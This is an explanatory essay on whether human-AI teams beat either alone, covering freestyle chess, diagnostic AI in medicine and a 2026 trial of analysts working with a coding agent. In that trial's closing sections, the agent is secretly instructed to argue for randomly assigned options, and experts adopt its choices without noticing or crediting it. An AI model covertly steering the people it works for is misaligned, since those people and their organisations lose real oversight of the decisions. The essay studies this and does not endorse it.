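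The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. They were rated roughly 1700 and 1400, while grandmasters are usually above 2500. Without computers, a player rated 1700 would expect to score about one point in a hundred games against an opponent rated 2500.

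Kasparov concluded that process matters, because a weak player with a machine and a good way of using it had beaten strong computers and, more remarkably, strong players who used their machines less well. If this holds generally, combining human and AI work in better ways can improve results without a better AI. That is one of the conditions for teams to be a separate route to greater capability.

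One tournament is slim evidence for a general rule, though. When the amateurs' team entered again in June 2007, it came 54th of 112, according to the table in Nickel (2007), *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. The two amateurs were also "weak" only when they played unaided. Stephen had already run hundreds of games between engines to test the opening that won the last decisive game of the 2005 final. Their success fits the later finding that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task.

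### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different continuations. When one of them found something strong, they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, knowing which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge.

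In that last decisive game, their preparation covered the first 17 moves and left them with more time on the clock than they had started with. At move 23, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to displace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns, and they won. The engines' choice might have won too, so the game doesn't prove that overruling them helped. In very complicated positions the pair had too little time to check everything, and in an earlier match they chose a move that probably left them in a losing position.

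In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a person could help a chess engine. The person could steer its search towards promising moves, manage its time, and prepare a trap for an opposing engine whose stock of opening moves was known. They could also notice where engines disagreed and make them search deeper there. Cowen thought this last contribution would remain useful longest, since the others get harder as engines improve. But it also becomes less useful, because it is hard to tell which engine to trust when all of them are nearly perfect.

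Correspondence chess gave people much more time to contribute, because players have days for each move. Wolff Morrow, a leading American player, described his method in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). Morrow kept a notepad with separate sections for each type of move, such as pawn moves and knight moves. Morrow would play out the engine's plans, go back to look for alternatives, and make the engine examine moves that neither of them had considered. Morrow did not always play the move the engine scored highest.

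Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes such an override in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game, engines of the time favoured castling, which would have left Edwards a pawn ahead, but his opponent could then have made the extra pawn worthless by setting up a permanent blockade. Edwards saw this and moved a rook instead, heading for a different endgame that he could win. He won after 77 moves. The engines could not find the difference between the two choices because it lay too many moves ahead, beyond what players call their horizon.

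### Regan's measurements of move quality

Stories like these come from winners, but the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the human contribution across whole tournaments. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used the engine Rybka 3 to score the available moves in each position. A move's error is the gap between its score and the best move's score, in hundredths of a pawn. They then used a statistical model to estimate a rating on the usual chess scale from the moves that players chose.

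The researchers compared three freestyle finals from 2007 and 2008 with games that leading engines of the same period played alone, and with an engine tournament of 2013. The brackets give approximate 95 per cent ranges:

| Games | Estimated rating | Leaving out everything after move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
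| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams' lead of 121 points in the first column would win them about two-thirds of the points in a match. But engines playing alone tended to play longer games, and the long endings lowered their rating. Without the moves after move 60, the lead falls to 56 points, which would win the teams about 58 per cent of the points. By 2013, engines alone had nearly caught up with the freestyle teams of five years earlier, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' lead "does not survive to today".

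Even the smaller lead may not all be due to people. The engines in the comparison ran on one processor core each, while freestyle entrants could use as many computers as they could get. Some entrants were also not really teams, since five of the ten qualifiers for one of the three finals had got there by letting an engine play alone. Finally, Regan warns in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the rating method really measures similarity to Rybka 3 and probably stops distinguishing differences in strength well before 3100, which is where most of the ratings in the table lie.

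An earlier analysis by Regan, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, evaluated moves with a different engine, Stockfish 4, partly because many freestyle teams had used versions of Rybka. It compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly less than half of the performances with the lowest average error.

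The 2014 paper suggests a reason for this split. People steered games into more forcing positions, where one move is plainly better than the rest and any strong player will match the engine more often. Their high matching scores therefore partly reflect their style of play. By the model's estimate, a player rated 3050 would pick the engine's first choice 65 per cent of the time in the freestyle positions and 59.5 per cent in positions from the engines' own games.

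Regan's data also included correspondence championships, but these are a poor guide to what people add. Players had almost unlimited time, and even finalists regarded using engines as a grey area, so it is unclear how much engines contributed to any game.

### When the advantage faded

The human advantage showed early signs of decline in faster games. In the June 2007 qualifying event, which gave each side an hour plus 15 seconds a move, about half the field let engines play automatically, and an unattended engine on 32 processors came first. Nickel reported that many players wanted slower games because these would give people a better chance to contribute. A team led by the programmer of the Rybka engine still won the final, and the 32-processor engine finished sixth, according to Nickel's report *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

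In a November 2013 post, Cowen thought that people might have stopped improving on the engines' play. Some players on an internet forum believed that people no longer added anything in games of ninety minutes, though they still did in games with a day for each move. At faster speeds, human changes might add only noise or even do harm. Cowen's evidence was the forum discussion, and his post called for systematic testing.

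Little testing followed. Regan and colleagues knew of no freestyle event of comparable strength and prize money between 2008 and February 2014, when 30 entrants began a two-month tournament. Nickel (2014), in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that the English player Anson Williams and a team of helpers won. The result shows who used engines best, but not whether they played better than an engine would have alone. The only evidence on that question is a footnote by Regan and colleagues, whose preliminary analysis found no clear gain in quality over the engines of the day.

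The advantage lasted longer in correspondence chess. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th world championship with four wins and twelve draws. In an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2016), he said that success meant feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did. But wins were becoming rare. Draws rose from 75 per cent of games in the 25th championship final to 93.4 per cent in the 30th, according to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The share fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd, but only because one player lost 13 of 16 games. Without that player's games, about 97 per cent were draws.

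Edwards won that final with two wins, one because of an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws. A poster in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) thought the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move.

High draw rates are ambiguous evidence about whether the person still contributes. Nearly everyone in the field believes that perfect play leads to a draw, so a person could improve some moves and still draw every game because opponents no longer make losing mistakes. The draws do show that differences between teams hardly affect results any more. Testing whether the person still matters would require many games between teams and the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a large scale with current engines.

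The best estimate is that people stopped adding much to engines' play between 2008 and 2014 at ordinary tournament speeds, and around 2021 in correspondence chess. Edwards, the correspondence champion, dates the later change to engines built on neural networks. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he argued that people were still not entirely redundant, because computers fell short at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

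One of Edwards's games from the final shows how little such planning now achieves. Edwards planned to force the opponent to advance one pawn, square by square, until the rest of the position could be overwhelmed. Forcing the pawn forward a single square took 37 moves of manoeuvring. The next square would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

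Engines alone now play at least as well as human-engine teams at normal speeds, and in correspondence chess a person can rarely turn a draw into a win. Organisers have begun to change the game in response. Players in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* describe a high-level correspondence event whose games start from prescribed, unbalanced openings, because otherwise "it would all be draws". Readers' comments under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) discuss a scoring system that splits the points 3–1 in some draws, in favour of the side with more material.

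### How far the lesson carries

The rules of chess define winning, so the people in these teams supplied skill, not values. Chess is therefore evidence about the capability claim but hardly bears on the alignment claim. An engine playing alone still plays for checkmate, but a city that let software plan a new road would need someone to decide how much extra noise to accept for faster journeys.

People still influenced how the teams played, even when this no longer made the teams stronger. The 2014 entrants steered towards forcing positions, though their play was no longer clearly better than the engines'. Responsibility was also unusually simple. The operator of the 32-processor engine had come second last in an earlier final after software bugs and a botched restart. That operator bore the consequences, and nobody outside the tournament was harmed.

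It is much less certain whether other work will follow the same timetable. Cowen imagined someone who spends thirteen years correcting a program that reads medical scans, finds it harder each year to improve on the program, and one day adds nothing. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. The break-even arithmetic behind the decline also applies outside chess. Hidden information may not protect people from it. Cowen cites a claim that human-computer teams could not beat the machine at poker, where players can't see each other's cards.

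However, chess is exceptionally easy to score. Every game ends in an undisputed result, and an engine can play itself as often as the hardware allows. Someone drafting a housing law gets few results, waits years for them, and may find that tenants and landlords disagree about whether they are good. AI may improve more slowly at such work, and the people involved may know things about what others want that are not in any training data. Collins, in *A New Useless Class?*, calls it overly simplistic to extrapolate from freestyle chess. That caution applies both to the earlier use of the amateurs' victory as a model for future jobs and to the current use of the teams' decline as a forecast.

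People may stay useful for longer in work that is hard to score, but it is also harder to notice when they stop. Chess had exact results, public records of every move and a rating system, yet it is still impossible to say to within about five years when people stopped being useful to engines at tournament speeds. A law firm or a ministry has none of these, so its staff could stop adding anything to an AI's work without anyone knowing.

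## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Hospitals often find out whether a judgement was right, through a biopsy or a later diagnosis, unlike ministries or law firms. This has let researchers test human-AI teams in medicine on a large scale, sometimes with real patients. AI clearly helped in breast screening. In some other experiments, doctors gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In others, they made mistakes because they followed a faulty AI.

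### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for standard screening. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who did not have cancer.

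In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read every examination in the standard screening group. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. They always knew the score, and were told to recall the riskiest 1 per cent of women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision.

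Lång and colleagues chose this design to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists who knew the score to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones. An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the scores concentrated the cancers:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
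|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists would have to read about 5,000 examinations in the lowest-risk group to find one cancer. Reading most of these only once saved a great deal of work. Over the whole trial, the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings than the standard group, and radiologists found more cancers in it, 338 against 262 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

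The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the software's scores. In the interim analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of them had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have alarmed 354 women in whom the screening found no cancer. The radiologists reduced that number to 53, although some of the women they cleared may have had cancers that came to light later. They also recalled 114 women with lower scores because the women had reported symptoms, such as a lump, that software reading only images cannot take into account.

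Some of the benefits remain uncertain. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the results did show that AI support was not appreciably worse. AI support also found more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some never would, and treating those harms patients without benefiting them. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

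MASAI shows augmentation against a demanding standard, since one radiologist with AI usually replaced two without it. It cannot show complementarity because the AI did not decide alone in any group, and the researchers never ran it on the standard group's images. The AI might have performed well alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of British screening, an AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also recalled more women, 6.5 per cent compared with 5.5. If the Swedish software behaves similarly, the radiologists may have contributed mainly by preventing false alarms rather than by finding cancers.

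### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professional radiologists use an AI's predictions when nobody has reorganised the work around the AI. They varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient, which the AI lacked. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that more than 225 radiologists took part and that the AI, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Most would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI, but on average seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy, while seeing the contextual information did.

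The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, moving towards its prediction but not as far as its accuracy justified. They also double-counted evidence by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray and so shared much of their evidence.

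Suppose that one in ten patients in a certain group has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the X-ray is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so a radiologist who sees one raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. An AI that relies only on the same shadow also reports 40 per cent. Its report adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 40 per cent. But a radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, and arrives at 80 per cent.

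In this example, under-reliance would do some good. A radiologist who gave the AI's evidence half its weight would arrive at about 62 per cent, which is wrong but closer to the truth than 80. But when the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed, halving the weight loses useful information. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others. Doctors need to know how much of the AI's evidence they already have, and they can't learn that from a probability on a screen.

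Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The AI would probably decide the cases it is confident about, and radiologists would read the others without seeing its prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since developed the idea with the cardiologist Eric Topol, and Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes their three options. The AI can prepare the patient's background before the radiologist interprets the images, the radiologist can interpret first and leave the AI to draft the report, or the hospital can divide cases by difficulty.

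Dividing cases this way removes the human check from the cases in which the AI is confident, so its safety depends on how reliable that confidence is. Moehring suggested the less drastic remedies of training doctors to combine probabilities, or training AI to look for what doctors tend to miss, so that its evidence overlaps less with theirs.

Radiologists may also neglect the AI less once they use it every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12 per cent by the second year. During the rollout, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually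 right, or they may have had less time to question it, and rates of agreement alone cannot show which.

### What doctors do when the AI fails

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero in the last ten. In those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

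When the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, the doctors were right 81 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They must have wrongly rejected between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its single error. When the AI was right 60 or 50 per cent of the time, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors judging alone. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong and only two answers were possible, the doctors corrected it 58 per cent of the time.

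When asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen reported it when asked explicitly about changes in the system.

Half the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial judgements were still about as accurate as at the start, but some participants then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their initial judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. With 24 people in each group, the study is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it showed no sign of the benefit that Sterz and colleagues had reported for this approach.

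The conditions were artificial. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI failed much faster than a real system probably would, which should have made the failure easier to notice. But participants saw only ten cases at each stage, and the procedure did not reveal the right answers, so they had to rely almost entirely on what they heard.

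Two experiments suggest that AI errors make people worse at reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. In the other study, which tested for errors of omission, ten British readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Both studies contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they show that doctors are susceptible to these errors but not how many patients would be harmed.

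Doctors have also used a real system without recognising how badly it was failing. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge how a program performs across thousands.

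### Doctors using language models

Language models produce whole diagnoses in fluent prose, rather than a score or a mark on an image. Sánchez's search, updated in August 2026, found only one eligible randomised trial of whether this improves doctors' open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of complex cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 74 per cent for those using conventional resources. A difference that small could easily have arisen by chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

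Goh and colleagues suggest the doctors may have asked the model poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. It also used six written cases and a model that is several generations old. Newer models may have widened the gap between the AI alone and doctors using it, or doctors may have narrowed it by learning to use AI better.

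*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial, in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious mistakes in the model's advice on three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice, so their training and the freedom not to consult the model did not fully protect them.

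Part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice. Every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless. But if the doctors had reliably spotted and discarded the errors, they should have lost only the benefit of sound advice on those cases, which Goh's trial suggests was small.

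Sánchez proposes a reason why doctors can both ignore good advice and follow bad advice. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Doctors who cannot easily tell good advice from bad will then accept or reject it for poor reasons, such as how well it fits their first guess. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the results with both mammography and language models.

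In a JAMA article covered by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors should step aside where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, because having people correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. The pooled results across fields support their argument for tasks where AI alone is better. However, written cases are weak evidence that AI is better than doctors, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

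### Deskilling

Working with AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors performed *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

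The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* = 0.009), and it persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors. But doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts, and the study cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention when the AI was off. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors and treats this result as an early signal.

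Even if the drop is real, patients could still benefit overall. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points, more than the 6 points lost when doctors worked without it. The loss matters more for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is less able to spot those the AI misses. Asking doctors to judge first did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take extra time.

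### Workflows that help doctors catch errors

Doctors catch more of an AI's errors when they can easily check its output or have information it lacks. The Swedish radiologists had both advantages, since the software marked places to look at and women reported their symptoms. They could also refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

Such meetings are an imperfect safeguard. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of about 45,600 British women to test replacing the second of two human readers with AI. Pairs of readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader, and at one of the two centres they reviewed every recall. Their decisions cut the share of healthy women recalled from 11.8 to 3.2 per cent. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed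 with it within about three years. The AI and the first reader had between them flagged 32 per cent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9 per cent remained flagged after the review.

The readers often had reasonable grounds for overruling the AI. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of the overruled cases. In 36 of these, the AI had correctly flagged the woman but had not marked the right place, so it was apparently right for the wrong reason. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Earlier images of the same woman influenced many of the decisions, which shows that extra information can also lead people to reject a correct warning. The final results were about as accurate as those of two human readers and took an estimated 40 per cent less reading time, but most of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier was lost.

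*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than conventional double reading. The judgement-first condition of the heart-sound experiment also kept the first judgements independent, but each doctor then decided privately whether to give way to the AI, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD a disagreement automatically brought the case to other people. That may be why independent first judgements helped only in ScreenTrustCAD, although the tasks also differed in many ways.

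None of these arrangements reliably reveals when a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice this than doctors working under time pressure, because they can track a system's results across many patients. Lång and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of any AI used in screening. For example, a hospital could track how often the AI flags patients each month and compare a sample of its answers with later diagnoses.

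Responsibility still falls mainly on the individual doctor. The American drug regulator, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as BMJ Future Health (2026) notes. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, so there is little record yet of who pays when these teams fail. It seems fair to hold a radiologist responsible for dismissing a clearly marked tumour, but it is much harder to justify blaming a doctor for missing a gradual malfunction that only six of 48 participants mentioned without prompting.

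## Expert analysts working with a coding agent

Professional work is full of judgement calls where competent people could defend more than one answer, such as whether an analyst should judge a farm by its harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. No test can settle that choice, whereas a biopsy or a later scan can show whether a doctor was right to follow an AI. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent may write the code and run the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

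If that is right, people should matter most in judgement calls as AI improves. Correction and spoiling rates cannot test this, because neither answer to a judgement call is an error. Researchers can instead measure deferral, which means letting the AI settle a choice that is formally the person's. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured deferral in a randomised trial published in October 2026.

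### The farming-cooperative task

The trial involved 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and was looking for a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Participants worked for around an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which also ran the study, and then submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

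On the way to the estimate, they had to make four analytical choices. The data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
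| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |

Both options were defensible each time, but they could lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose farms in the programme harvest 5 per cent more per hectare but spend 3 per cent more per hectare. The increase in yield per hectare meets the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 2 per cent, which falls short. How the farms are weighted can matter as much. If 80 small farms grow 40 per cent of the crop and gain 5 per cent, and 20 large farms grow the rest and gain 1 per cent, the average farm gains 4.2 per cent but total production rises by only 2.6 per cent.

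Each method of comparison depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check. Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with the others, allowing for recorded differences. It goes wrong if better farmers were keener to enrol and the records don't capture their skill. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. This removes any fixed advantage, but it goes wrong if the groups would have improved at different rates anyway.

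For each participant, separate coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. Participants did not know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to promote its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. If participants whose agent favoured yield per hectare chose that measure more often than those whose agent favoured the alternative, the difference must be due to the agent's lean or to chance.

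### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The main measure was how much more often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one, and the difference was 72 percentage points. These are two measures of the same result. If the agent's preference decided 72 per cent of the choices, the other 28 per cent would have been the same whichever option it favoured. Half of those would match its preference by chance, and 72 plus 14 makes 86.

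The researchers had registered four effects to test:

| Effect of the agent's lean on | Size, in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option people took on the four analytical choices | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Whether people abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Which final recommendation people made | 17 | 0.069 |
| Whether people recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

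When participants had already taken a side, they switched 60 per cent of the time if the agent disagreed and, judging from the 53-point effect, only about 7 per cent of the time if it agreed. Because they already had a view, their switching is harder to dismiss as indifference. But this result probably rests on far fewer decisions than the first, because KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one in 77 per cent of decisions.

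The last two effects were not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that arguing for a recommendation directly changes it. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Each participant made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, and a simple comparison between two groups of 25 people has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 per cent of participants' recommendations from the agent's leans on the four analytical choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The exact figure needs confirming with new participants, since the four leans could combine in sixteen ways and the trial had only about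 three people for each combination.

The recommendation depends on whether the estimate clears the board's threshold of 3 to 4 per cent, so an analyst mostly settles the outcome by choosing the measure, the method, the farms and the weights. A manager who questions only the final recommendation would therefore miss the choices that led to it.

### Faster work with fewer serious flaws

The agent also appears to have improved the work. Another 11 people did the analysis without an agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

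The gap in flaws, about six people in 11 against three in 50, is too wide to put down to luck. But only what the agent favoured was randomly assigned, not who had an agent. The 11 may have differed from the 50 in skill, motivation or familiarity with the software, and any of these could explain part of the gap. The comparison is suggestive evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't show whether there was complementarity.

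If the improvement is real, it makes the deferral harder to notice. An employer who checks the code and the calculations will find fewer mistakes and may reasonably trust the team more, even though the agent now makes the choices that decide the answer.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately but seldom mentioned the agent's part when explaining them. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that no participant guessed that the agent had been assigned a side, and that those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

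Some of this is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. Someone who asks an analyst to justify a statistical method wants the reasons for it, and analysts don't usually add where they first heard them. An analyst whom the agent had openly persuaded would also repeat its arguments. The agent's arguments were honest, so nobody had reason to suspect a coin flip. Although 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, nearly half did not.

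The results show that an outsider could not have detected the agent's influence by reading the analysts' explanations. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Organisations that require staff to disclose AI use will learn who used an agent but not which decisions it settled.

Professionals were poor at reporting what influenced their judgement even before they had AI. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations moved towards those prices by similar amounts, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their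 own judgement. A human colleague who spoke first and argued for one side might have moved the 50 analysts just as far. The trial had no human advisers for comparison, so it can't show that an AI has more influence than a person would.

### When deference becomes a loss of oversight

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. They had two defensible options and heard an honest argument for one of them. They had about an hour, and the cooperative was fictional, so they had no stake in it. Accepting a sound suggestion leaves more time for problems that have a right answer, and work on those problems seems to have gone well in this trial. Analysts working alone also make arbitrary choices between defensible methods, for example by using the one their university taught.

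The argument works when the choice makes no difference to anyone, but it fails when equally defensible options lead to different results. A cooperative short of land may care most about yield per hectare, while one whose members are in debt may care about yield per dollar. The analyst is supposed to choose the measure based on what the members want. An analyst who accepts the agent's measure because its justification sounds reasonable has left the members' priorities out of the decision.

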